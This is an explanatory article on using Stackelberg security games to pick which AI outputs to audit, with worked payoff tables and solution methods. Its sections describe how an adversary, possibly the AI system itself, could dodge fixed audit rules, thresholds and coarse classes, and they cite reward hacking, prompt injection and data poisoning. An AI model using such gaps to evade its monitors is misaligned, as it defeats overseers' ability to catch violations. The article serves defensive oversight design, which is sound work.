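# Stackelberg security games for deciding which AI outputs to audit

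## What is a security game, and why use one to review AI outputs?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of guarding many targets with too few guards. One player, the defender, commits to a plan for dividing limited protection among the targets. The other player, the attacker, studies the plan and then strikes wherever the prospects look best. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in the 1930s analysed markets in which one firm sets its output first and a rival reacts. Since about 2007, security agencies have used such games to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and patrols.

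The same model fits the newer problem of deciding which AI outputs to check, since AI systems now produce more work than people can check. An audit here is an expensive check of an AI output, by a person or an automated reviewer, that can establish whether the output broke the rules. The review budget is the number of audits (or hours of review) available in a period, and it is small relative to the volume of output.

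### How scarce review has become

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the results through records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they go in. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and about 90% of them were labeled as written by AI. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

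The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received written comments from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. They also consider the company unusually well suited to AI adoption, so other firms may see smaller effects. A count of reversals has a further limitation for auditing, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and would miss a change built to escape notice.

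The gap is much wider inside a company that builds AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company oversees its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work with some independence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A second monitor reviews the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the flagged transcripts are about one or two in every thousand. If both figures cover the same set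 of transcripts, the total is between 50 and 100 million a week, and people review about one in every one to two million.

These figures come from the company itself, and they describe a system that does a great deal of automated checking before human review. Still, hiring more people could not plausibly raise 50 to 50 million, so the useful question is how to choose the 50.

### Why a fixed rule fails

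Suppose an AI coding agent submits three changes every day: one to the login code, one to an ordinary product feature and one to the documentation. A reviewer has time to audit only one of them. The obvious rule is to audit the login change every day, since a hidden flaw there would do the most harm.

This rule works well if the only worry is honest mistakes, because where they occur doesn't depend on what gets audited. But an adversary who knows the rule will put the flaw in the product feature instead of the login code. The chance of an audit there is zero, so the reviewer will never find the flaw, however hard they work.

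Rotating audits on a fixed schedule doesn't fix this. A reviewer who audits the login code on Mondays and the feature on Tuesdays covers both each week, but anyone who knows the schedule knows which day is safe for which change. A suspicion score with a fixed cut-off doesn't fix it either, because the adversary can aim to stay below the cut-off. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* about filters that screen poisoned examples out of training data, which encourage an adaptive adversary to craft examples that fall just below the threshold.

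Keeping the audit rule secret helps only as long as the secret lasts. Each audit is a clue to the next one, so attackers can eventually work out in full a rule that has no randomness. Kim and colleagues argue that even limited leakage, or regularities in how reviewers work, can give attackers enough information to exploit a deterministic pattern.

When a reviewer selects outputs to audit at random, an adversary can know the audit policy exactly and still not know which outputs will be audited. The audit policy is the rule for selecting outputs, including the probabilities it uses. The audit rate is the probability that an output of a given class is audited, and the draw is the random outcome that determines whether a particular output is audited. The reviewer therefore needs to keep only the draw secret, which is far less to protect than the whole policy.

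### The parts of the game

In the standard model, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the defender has a set of resources, and there is a set of targets that the attacker can strike. In the example, the targets are the three changes. A pure strategy for the defender is one allocation of resources, such as auditing the login change. A pure strategy for the attacker is the choice of one target. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and for the defender it amounts to a set of audit rates. With one audit a day, the rates for the three changes can add up to at most 1.

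Each target has four payoffs, since each player receives one payoff if the attacker strikes the target when it is covered and another if it is uncovered. The only restriction on their values is that coverage never hurts the defender or helps the attacker. The model also usually assumes that payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether that target is covered, so auditing the documentation doesn't change the payoffs from an attack on the login code. This assumption keeps the game small enough to solve, but it rules out cases where two flaws are harmless separately and dangerous together.

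The payoffs below are invented for illustration. We assume that an audit always finds the flaw and that the reviewer removes it in time, so the defender loses nothing from a covered attack.

| Change | Defender, audited | Defender, not audited | Attacker, audited | Attacker, not audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | 0 | −10 | −2 | 8 |
| Product feature | 0 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| Documentation | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

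If *c* is the audit rate of a target, the attacker's expected payoff from striking it is

(1 − *c*) × (payoff if not audited) + *c* × (payoff if audited).

That comes to 8 − 10*c* for the login code, 4 − 6*c* for the feature, and 1 − 3*c* for the documentation. The attacker's best response is the target with the largest number at the audit rates the defender has chosen.

If the reviewer always audits the login change, the attacker's best response is to target the feature, for a payoff of 4, and the defender loses 4. Auditing each change with probability one third is worse for the defender. The login change is then worth about 4.7 to the attacker, more than either of the other two, and the attack gets through two times in three, so the defender's expected loss is about 6.7. Randomizing is therefore not enough by itself, and the reviewer also has to audit the more important targets at higher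 rates.

Suppose the reviewer audits the login change on 65% of days and the feature on 35%, choosing at random each morning. Attacking the login code is now worth 1.5 to the attacker, the feature 1.9 and the documentation 1. The attacker therefore chooses the feature, which goes unaudited 65% of the time, so the defender's expected loss is 65% of 4, or 2.6. This is well below the loss under the fixed rule, even though the reviewer still does only one audit a day and the attacker knows the rates.

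The documentation gets no audits under this policy. An attacker will use an unaudited target only if it is worth more than the audited ones, and the documentation isn't. Leaving a target unaudited can be reasonable, but it is a mistake when that target is the attacker's best option.

#### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The reviewer can do slightly better than audit rates of 65% for the login code and 35% for the feature. Moving audits from the login code to the feature lowers the loss as long as the attacker keeps choosing the feature. At rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, the two targets are worth the same to the attacker, 1.75 each. If the reviewer moves any more audits, the attacker switches to the login code, where the loss is much larger. The best policy is therefore to audit at 62.5% and 37.5%, but the result depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. The defender's expected loss is 2.5 if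 the attacker chooses the feature and 3.75 if the attacker chooses the login code.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender makes the best commitment it can, given that the attacker will choose its own best response and break ties in the defender's favour. In the example, the defender commits to rates of 62.5%, 37.5% and zero, and the attacker strikes the feature.

The tie-breaking clause assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. The defender can get almost the same result without that assumption, because at 63% and 37% the attacker strictly prefers the feature, and the expected loss is 2.52 instead of 2.5. If ties always went against the defender, no best policy would exist, because every policy just short of the tie could be improved by moving slightly closer, but the tie itself would be bad. The favourable assumption avoids this problem, but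 it hides how much a small error can matter near the tie. If the reviewer has the attacker's payoffs slightly wrong, the attack may land on the login code after all, so a careful reviewer would keep some distance from the tie.

With three targets a person can find these rates by hand; larger games need an optimization program.

### Airport checkpoints and wildlife patrols

The model's reputation rests largely on its use in physical security. Kim and colleagues cite its use by the air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and credit such systems with saving the US government over $100 million. Milind Tambe, one of the paper's co-authors, led the research group behind many of these systems. The savings figure also doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented.

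The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) in 2007. It randomized where and when officers set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which terminals the dog units patrolled at which hours. The police estimated how much harm an attack on each place would do, and the program used those estimates to produce an unpredictable schedule that covered the more valuable places more often.

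ARMOR's developers could test its schedules against simulated attackers, compare them with simpler ways of randomizing, and ask officers whether they were workable. The police could also count checkpoint results, such as weapons seizures and arrests. None of this shows that the schedules deterred a terrorist attack. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one would be likely under the old schedules too, and there was no identical airport still using those schedules for comparison. The checkpoint counts are also ambiguous, because a rise in seizures could mean better checkpoints or more people carrying weapons, and a fall could mean deterrence or checkpoints in the wrong places.

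Poaching is a better test in one respect, because it happens all the time and leaves traces. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, plans ranger patrols through protected areas, and its developers ran early field trials in Uganda and Malaysia in the mid-2010s. PAWS randomized the patrol routes, within the limits of what rangers could walk in a day over the terrain. Rangers recorded signs of human activity, such as snares and camps. In later trials, rangers searched areas that a predictive model had rated as high or low risk, without knowing the ratings. Comparing what they found in the two groups tested whether the model could predict where poachers would be.

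*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) lists protecting wildlife from poaching among the field's successful projects (Fang had worked on PAWS). This seems fair as a claim about finding snares, but finding snares can't establish that patrols deter poachers. If patrols improve, rangers find *more* snares even if poachers set the same number. If the finds later drop, poachers may have given up, moved to the next valley or learned to hide snares better. Deterrence should reduce the number of snares that poachers set, but patrols observe only the ones they find. To measure deterrence, one would want to assign patrol policies to areas at random and then search all the areas equally hard, including neighbouring land to which poachers might have moved. Rangers seldom have the staff for that.

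Field evidence suggests that organizations can run these schedules in practice with ordinary staff, and that PAWS could help rangers find things. The size of the schedules' deterrent effect is still largely an inference from the model.

Reviewing AI outputs resembles these cases in two ways. First, the defender cannot check everything. The police could not stop every car, and people cannot read tens of millions of transcripts a week. Second, the adversary can study the defender. A terrorist can watch checkpoints for weeks before acting, and a poacher may have spent years learning where rangers go. An AI system may learn something about how its overseers review its work, from documents or from the consequences of its earlier outputs. Kim and colleagues, who propose using security games across the training, testing and deployment of AI systems, concede that an adversary with full knowledge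 of the audit policy is unrealistic. They keep this conservative assumption because, they argue, a policy robust to partial leakage is likely to hold up in milder conditions too.

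## Who is the attacker, and what are the targets, when the thing reviewed is AI output?

The coding example didn't specify who the attacker was. The agent that wrote the login code could have planted the flaw, an outsider could have caused it by tampering with something the agent read, or it could be an accident. The numbers in the payoff table are different in each case. The targets also need to be defined, because AI output doesn't usually arrive as a short list of separate items, like the three changes a day in the example.

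### The proposal by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues published their proposal in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. The paper contains no experiments and no solved game for any of the three uses it suggests, so it is best read as an argument about where the model might fit.

One use is checking training data. Developers tune models on human annotators' judgments of which of two answers is better, and an annotator can deliberately corrupt those judgments. Kim and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 1–5% of such data meaningfully shifted a model's outputs. The auditor would commit to a policy for rechecking samples, and the attacker would choose which data to corrupt. Another use is in deployment, where the scarce resource is good models rather than audits. A company has to divide its stronger and weaker models among tasks, expecting failures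 to occur where protection is weakest.

The use closest to auditing outputs is the evaluator-allocation problem. An organization wants to test a model in many domains, such as coding, medicine and law, but has too few reviewers, who are a mix of human experts and weaker AI models. The domains are the targets. Failures may be more common in coding but far more harmful in medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of coding answers contain an error that does 1 unit of harm, and 0.5% of medical answers contain an error that does 40. The expected harm from a thousand answers is then 50 units in coding and 200 in medicine, so medicine should get more of the reviewers, provided that an hour of review removes a similar share of the harm in both. The game determines only how much effort each domain gets. Within a domain, the reviewers still have to find the failures by their usual methods,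 such as red-teaming (testing by simulated attack).

Kim and colleagues let the adversary in this problem represent either uncertainty about where failures occur or an attacker who exploits lightly monitored areas. The difference matters, as it did for the fixed audit rule, because the 5% and the 0.5% are a sound guide to where reviewers should go only if nobody is choosing where the failures happen.

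The paper identifies several open problems. Assigning a payoff to a poisoned sample requires estimating how much that sample changes the finished model, while annotators may be colluding. Payoffs for evaluation should reflect rare disasters rather than average error. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework treats them as one pool of resources. Many tasks are chains of smaller tasks, so it is unclear what the target is. Data on real attackers is scarce. In deployment, failures can be subtle or delayed, and the payoffs may shift rapidly.

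Kim and colleagues want to model the behaviour of the people and institutions around an AI system (annotators, trainers, auditors, developers), and they treat these as the agents rather than the AI model. Using the game against a model that may itself misbehave is therefore a step they avoid, and it needs a separate justification.

### Four readings of the attacker

The easiest attacker to justify is a malicious user who asks the system for something forbidden, such as help with a fraud. This person wants money or revenge and loses something if the company closes the account. The standard model fits such a user, including the idea that a high enough audit rate could deter them. It fits less well in that a customer sees much less than an operator does. In *PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing AI agents that use tools, the customer cannot inspect the database or the agent's instructions, while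 the operator can read the full record afterwards. A user would have to infer audit rates from what happens to accounts, so full knowledge of the policy is a generous assumption. The model also fits less well because there are many users. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) points out that inspection costs in security games do not grow with the number of attackers. One patrol guards a terminal against everybody who comes there, whereas each user's transcript has to be audited separately.

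An agent can also do harm when its user is innocent. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent later reads, and the agent follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the typical case: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and the external source. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contestants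 knew more about each agent's situation than real attackers usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

In this case the attacker's payoffs are the outsider's, and the outsider may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Retraining the agent may make it harder to fool, but it doesn't punish the person who wrote the email. If the attacker's payoff for an audited attack in the coding example changes from −2 to 0, the best audit rates become about 67% for the login code and 33% for the feature, and the defender's expected loss rises from 2.5 to about 2.7. The outsider also has fewer targets to choose from. For example, they can't target the documentation if the agent reads no outside material while writing it.

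A third possibility is that training rewarded the violation. An agent whose reward depends on passing software tests may collect that reward by rigging the tests. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver, which answers, and an auditor, which may check the answer. They call a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal raises its probability, and make no claim that the model reasons about rewards. Let *p* be the audit rate, *d* the reward that the solver forfeits when an audit finds a violation, and *g* the extra gain from violating. Training favours compliance when

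*p* × *d* > *g*.

Their model assumes the gain *g*, which they don't measure. They motivate it by pointing out that ordinary training can favour plausible wrong answers over admitting uncertainty.

The inequality describes training, when the auditor's verdicts feed into the reward. It doesn't show that a released model weighs its chances of being caught. If its weights no longer change, the model keeps the dispositions it learned in training, so raising the audit rate from 10% to 30% will change its behaviour only if it can detect the new rate and is disposed to respond to it.

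"The AI's payoff" is a modelling device here, useful to the extent that it predicts what the AI does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a good prediction shows only that a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks just like one wandering about. An auditor has a similar difficulty with an AI system that has never broken a rule, because a deterred system and an indifferent one leave the same records.

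*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour. They are very strong, and include full observability and optimal pursuit of the goal. Another condition is that the observer can design the agent's environments, which an auditor can do to a small extent by changing the audit rates for some kinds of output. The auditor can then see whether violations move elsewhere. If they do, a payoff table that predicted the movement is useful, whether or not the system has goals. If they don't, a fixed error rate would describe the system as well as a payoff table would.

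The remaining reading drops intent. Kim and colleagues allow the adversary to be "nature", meaning the worst thing that could happen, and the auditor can then set the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss. In the coding example, this gives audit rates of about 71% for the login code and 29% for the feature, which keep the expected loss to at most 2.9 wherever the flaw is. At the earlier rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, the expected loss from a flaw in the login code would be 3.75. This guarantee doesn't depend on guessing what an AI system wants, but it is pessimistic about honest mistakes. If the reviewer knew that these were equally likely in all three changes, it would be best to audit the login code every day.

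Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check for the company's coding agent, lists similar causes: an agent that exceeds its instructions in trying to help, an honest mistake, an injected instruction and a misaligned model. It concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This seems right for an action already under review, but the cause still affects which actions to review. In the coding example, the login code's audit rate is between 62.5% and 71% in the three adversarial versions, but 100% when honest mistakes are known and evenly spread. The rate therefore depends more here on whether anything responds to the audits than on exactly whose payoffs are in the table.

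### Transcripts, actions and checkpoints

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one output. It could be a transcript of a whole session, a single action within the session (such as running a command), or a checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

There are many transcripts, and people read them after the event. AI News reports that an automated monitor at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in about five months and passed about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, to human reviewers. That is a little under 50 a week, much like Anthropic's figure. A transcript shows how separate steps fit together, but Dziemian and colleagues consider the logs of agents' tool use too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice. Late review also changes the payoffs. The coding example assumed that the reviewer removes the flaw in time. If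 the code has been running for a week when the audit finds the flaw, some of the harm has already happened, and each audit is worth less.

Some actions, such as sending an email, need an audit before they take effect because they can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses software, and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Checking only those in advance would make the queue more than a hundred times shorter, though the 0.8% figure relies on the judgment of Anthropic's own model, Claude, which had limited context for each call. Time spent on these checks delays the agent, unlike time spent reviewing transcripts.

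Reviewing actions one after another also wears people out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. Still, people who approve by reflex aren't auditing, so a review budget that counts clicks will overstate how much checking takes place. Automated reviewers make mistakes too. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that inspected every action detected 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of 68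 safe ones.

There are few checkpoints, but each takes many tests to audit because a fault may appear only rarely. If a certain kind of prompt makes a model misbehave 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 600 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the rate is one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 attempts, more than all those in the prompt injection competition. But finding a fault before release prevents all the bad outputs it would have caused.

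Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble one another, because training changes a model gradually, as Agarwal and colleagues note of their own agents. An audit of one checkpoint therefore reveals something about those just before and after it. This breaks the standard assumption that coverage of one target has no bearing on an attack on another, and it favours spreading audits out over a training run instead of drawing each checkpoint independently. However, the resemblance can fail if a batch of bad data arrives between two audits. Kim and colleagues cite work in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model, whatever its size. Because the person who supplied the data may have chosen when to do so, while the model did not choose which of its checkpoints would be faulty, it makes sense at this level to model the attacker as a malicious contributor or to assume the worst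 case.

### Grouping outputs into classes

The auditor sorts outputs into classes and treats each class as a target, giving every output in a class the same audit rate, because nobody can write down separate payoffs for 50 million transcripts. The sorting has to use features available before anyone reads the output closely, such as the tool involved, the files it touches, or where the data is going.

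Anthropic's study of tool calls shows how a first draft of the target list might look, although the company was measuring how people use agents, not planning audits. Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers grouped similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, for instance, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7.

An auditor needs three estimates for each class, of which harm is the most familiar. To compare automated and manual approval, Anthropic used a severity scale on which 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Describing points on the scale helps graders agree, but the numbers only rank the harms. A 10 could easily be a thousand times worse than a 7. Averaging over probabilities in a game requires knowing roughly how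 many times worse one harm is than another, so somebody has to convert the scale into a common unit, such as money or hours of repair.

The attacker's gain depends on who the attacker is. A malicious user gains whatever the violation would give them, a hijacked agent's gain is what the outsider would get, and a model in training gains extra reward. In the worst case, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Errors in these estimates can shift the best audit rates. Review time is the easiest of the three to estimate, since a team can time a sample of audits. If a class has *n* outputs that take *t* hours each, auditing it at rate *c* uses *n* × *t* × *c* hours on average, and the total over all classes has to fit the review budget. For example, auditing 3% of 2,000 outputs at ten minutes each takes ten hours.

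Putting harmless and dangerous outputs in the same class causes problems. Anthropic gives the example of a git push, the command that sends code to a shared repository. The same push can be routine if the destination is private or a leak if it is public. With all pushes in one class, the reviewer spends most audits on the routine ones. The average harm of the class will also look low, but the average is the right figure only for faults that nobody places deliberately. An attacker who can choose any push will choose the leak, so against an attacker the harm figure for a class should be close to the harm of its worst output.

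In the coding example, suppose the team sorts changes by product area and puts the login code in the same class as the documentation, which that day happens to explain how to log in. Both must now have the same audit rate. With one audit a day, the reviewer's best policy is to audit each of them about 45% of the time and the feature about 9%. The defender's expected loss rises from 2.5 to about 3.6, because the reviewer does as many audits as before but uses about 45% of them on documentation that no attacker would have targeted. Splitting the class fixes this, as long as the property that distinguishes the two kinds of change is visible in advance. For pushes, that property is the destination, and Anthropic changed its automated check to look at the destination before the push runs.

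### Does an open-ended output space have any targets?

Earlier security games had well-defined, discrete targets, such as the terminals of an airport. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems, by contrast, perform a vast and open-ended range of tasks. If nobody can list the ways in which an output might do harm, it is not obvious what the audit rates should apply to.

The usual reply is that coarse classes are enough if one of them is "everything else". This is mathematically correct, because the game needs every output to fall into exactly one class but doesn't need a list of possible failures. Anthropic's coding agent already works this way. It allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without a check, and sends everything else, including actions the designers didn't think of, to an automated check.

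The reply doesn't supply a payoff for the residual class. The most useful suggestion for setting one comes from David C, who takes the impact of a hijacked agent to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent's permissions form a finite list even when its possible outputs don't. An agent that can only read files cannot delete a database, however strange its output, so classes based on what an output is able to do set an upper bound on harms that nobody foresaw. This works for actions, but much less well for text that people will act on, such as medical advice, or for code that someone else will run with wider permissions.

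The residual class also has to stay small. If 10,000 outputs a day fall into it and the team can audit only 50, its audit rate is at most 0.5%, even if the team does all its audits there, and an adversary who knows this will exploit it. When reviewers keep finding the same kind of output in the residual class, they should give that kind its own class. Adversaries may also try to get a dangerous output into a lightly audited class, which is easy if the sorting relies on the agent's description of its own work. Similarly, Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from its automated check because the agent could otherwise use them to steer the check toward a bad decision.

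The objection still applies to harm that no single output contains. One change may add a harmless-looking setting, and another, a week later, may add code that is dangerous only with that setting on. Each belongs in a low-risk class and would pass an audit there. Treating the whole session as the unit helps if both changes come from one session, but a patient attacker can split them across sessions. Finer classes won't fix this. The auditor would have to treat combinations of outputs as targets, and even 10,000 outputs form about 50 million pairs.

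## How are the best audit probabilities calculated?

After sorting outputs into classes and estimating the payoffs, an auditor can calculate the best audit rates. The calculation is awkward because the attacker's choice depends on the rates and can change abruptly. Starting from the best rates in the coding example, moving one percentage point of audits from the login code to the feature raises the expected loss from 2.5 to 3.85. A method that tries to improve the rates in small steps can easily cause a jump like this.

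### One linear program for each target

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that fixes the attacker's choice first and then works out the audit rates. Suppose the attacker is going to strike the login code. Among the rates that make the login code the attacker's best choice, the auditor finds those that give the auditor the smallest loss. The auditor repeats this for every target and keeps the rates with the smallest loss overall.

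Each question is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of unknowns. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, give a compact version. If the reviewers are interchangeable, it comes down to finding, for a chosen target *t*, the audit rates that

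- give the defender the highest expected payoff from an attack on *t*;
- leave every other target worth no more to the attacker than *t*;
- lie between 0 and 1, and add up to no more than the number of audits.

In the coding example, the program for the login code gives audit rates of 62.5% and 37.5% and a loss of 3.75. The program for the feature gives the same rates but a loss of 2.5, because there the attacker breaks the tie by choosing the feature. The program for the documentation has no solution. Attacking unaudited documentation is worth 1 to the attacker, and reducing the value of attacking the other two targets to 1 would take audit rates of 70% and 50%. That is 1.2 audits a day, and the reviewer has time for only one. The best solution is therefore the one with a loss of 2.5, which is the same equilibrium as before.

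The program without a solution is still useful for setting the budget. Raising the number of audits in a five-day week from five to slightly more than six would let the reviewer make the documentation the attacker's best choice, and the expected loss would fall from 2.5 to about 1.

Conitzer and Korzhyk show in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that the separate programs for each target can be combined into one. Solving them separately is easier to explain.

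The size of each program was a bigger obstacle, because the 2006 method has one unknown for every possible allocation of the audits. There are three unknowns for one audit among three changes and roughly 800 for the dog units at Los Angeles airport. With 10 audits among 100 targets there are 1.7 × 10¹³, and with 100 audits among 1,000 outputs there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) avoids this explosion by assuming that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender has covered it. Under this assumption, two policies with the same audit rate for each target are equally good, however they combine the individual audits, so the program needs only one unknown per target. In tests with five resources and 20 targets, the compact program took 0.002 seconds,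 while the fastest earlier solver took 4.68 minutes on average. The earlier solver ran out of memory on larger games.

### Lowering the attacker's best payoff

Kiekintveld and colleagues also found a method that needs no linear program, called ORIGAMI ("Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference"). It works whenever an audit always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

To see the steps in a larger example, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and its reviewers have time for 100 audits. These figures are made up for illustration.

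| Class | Outputs per day | Harm if a violation gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Code merges | 100 | 10 |
| Data analyses | 400 | 4 |
| Drafted emails | 500 | 1 |

One output a day contains a violation, and the attacker chooses which. Auditing that output always catches the violation in time to prevent harm. If the violation gets through, the attacker gains as much as the defender loses. The attacker loses nothing by being caught (a penalty would change the audit rates).

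With no audits, the attacker's best option is a merge, worth 10. The first audits all go to merges, because auditing anything else wouldn't change the attacker's choice. If the team audits each merge with probability *p*, a violation in one is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) to the attacker. Raising *p* to 60% takes 60 audits and lowers that value to 4.

At this point an analysis is as attractive as a merge. If the team put the other 40 audits into merges, the attacker would simply move to the analyses and still get 4. So the team has to make both classes less attractive at the same rate. Let *u* be the attacker's best payoff. Every class whose harm *v* is greater than *u* needs a rate that brings its value down to *u*, so *v* × (1 − *p*) = *u*, or

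*p* = 1 − *u*/*v*.

Lowering *u* by 1 adds a tenth to the rate for merges and a quarter to the rate for analyses. With 100 merges and 400 analyses, that costs 10 + 100 = 110 audits. The remaining 40 audits therefore lower *u* by 40/110, or about 0.36, and it ends at 3.64. The same answer comes from setting the total number of audits equal to the budget:

100 × (1 − *u*/10) + 400 × (1 − *u*/4) = 100.

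The audit rates are 63.6% for merges, 9.1% for analyses and zero for emails. On average, the team audits about 64 merges and 36 analyses a day.

The formula changes slightly when being caught has some other value to the attacker. If an attack is worth *a* when the output isn't audited and *b* when it is, the audit rate is (*a* − *u*)/(*a* − *b*). In the coding example, where *u* is 1.75, this again gives 62.5% and 37.5%.

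Lowering the attacker's best payoff is clearly the right goal when the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that it also gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when those amounts differ. Auditing a target that the attacker already finds inferior has no effect. Making another target equally attractive can't hurt the defender, because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Once the budget has run out, the defender can raise the audit rate on one of the equally attractive targets only by lowering it on another, and the attacker will then prefer the less audited one.

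The method also stops if the audit rate for some target reaches 100% before the budget runs out. Suppose reviewers reach merges so late that a violation in one does 5 units of harm even when they catch it. The attacker still gets 5 when reviewers audit all 100 merges, and further effort can't lower that. Since an unaudited analysis is worth only 4 to the attacker, auditing every merge would be the best policy after all.

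With three classes, the calculation is short enough to do on paper. Speed matters more if each output has its own harm estimate, perhaps from an automated grader, because each output is then a separate target. In the 2009 tests, ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets in seconds, while the compact program took 13.3 minutes. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI took about an hour and a half on a computer with 2 GB of memory.

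### What the equilibrium gains over simpler rules

The table compares the equilibrium with three rules a team might adopt without game theory. The last column gives the expected harm when the attacker knows the rates and chooses the best target.

| Policy | Merges | Analyses | Emails | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Rates in proportion to harm | 32.3% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 6.8 |
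| Merges only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Equilibrium | 63.6% | 9.1% | 0% | 3.64 |

Uniform auditing is the worst of these, because half the audits go to emails and the attacker gets a merge through nine times in ten. Setting rates in proportion to harm is much worse than auditing only merges, because it spends about two-thirds of the budget on analyses and emails while a merge remains the attacker's best option.

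Auditing every merge and nothing else comes within 10% of the equilibrium, so most of the gain here comes from auditing the right class of output. But 40 of those audits a day are unnecessary against this attacker. Auditing a random 60% of merges would also hold the worst-case harm to 4, because the attacker would get no more from a merge than from an unaudited analysis.

The calculation also gives the value of a larger budget. Each of the first 60 audits lowers the worst-case harm by 0.1. After that, each one lowers it by only about 0.009, because the team has to protect 400 analyses along with the merges. Lowering the harm from 3.64 to 1 would take 390 audits a day, nearly four times the original budget. Beyond that, emails would need audits too, and each further audit would lower the harm by less than 0.002.

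### Why the emails go unaudited

Like the documentation in the coding example, the emails go unaudited because the attacker has a better target. An unaudited email is worth 1 to the attacker, and the best alternative is worth 3.64. The team only needs to believe that a violation in an email does less than 3.64 units of harm, not that emails are harmless.

That belief could be wrong. If some emails contain customer data whose leak would do 5 units of harm, the attacker will choose one of those emails and succeed every time, because the team audits no emails. If the team had assumed that any of the 500 emails could do that much harm, it would have audited 54.5% of merges and 9.1% of emails, and the worst-case harm would have been 4.55. Changing that one estimate would have left the analyses unaudited instead of the emails.

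If the team never audits a class such as emails, it also won't notice when violations appear in it or ordinary mistakes become common, unless somebody outside the team complains. This is the main reason to keep a small random floor, a minimum audit rate for every class. A floor of 1% on emails uses five audits a day and raises the worst-case harm from 3.64 to 3.68.

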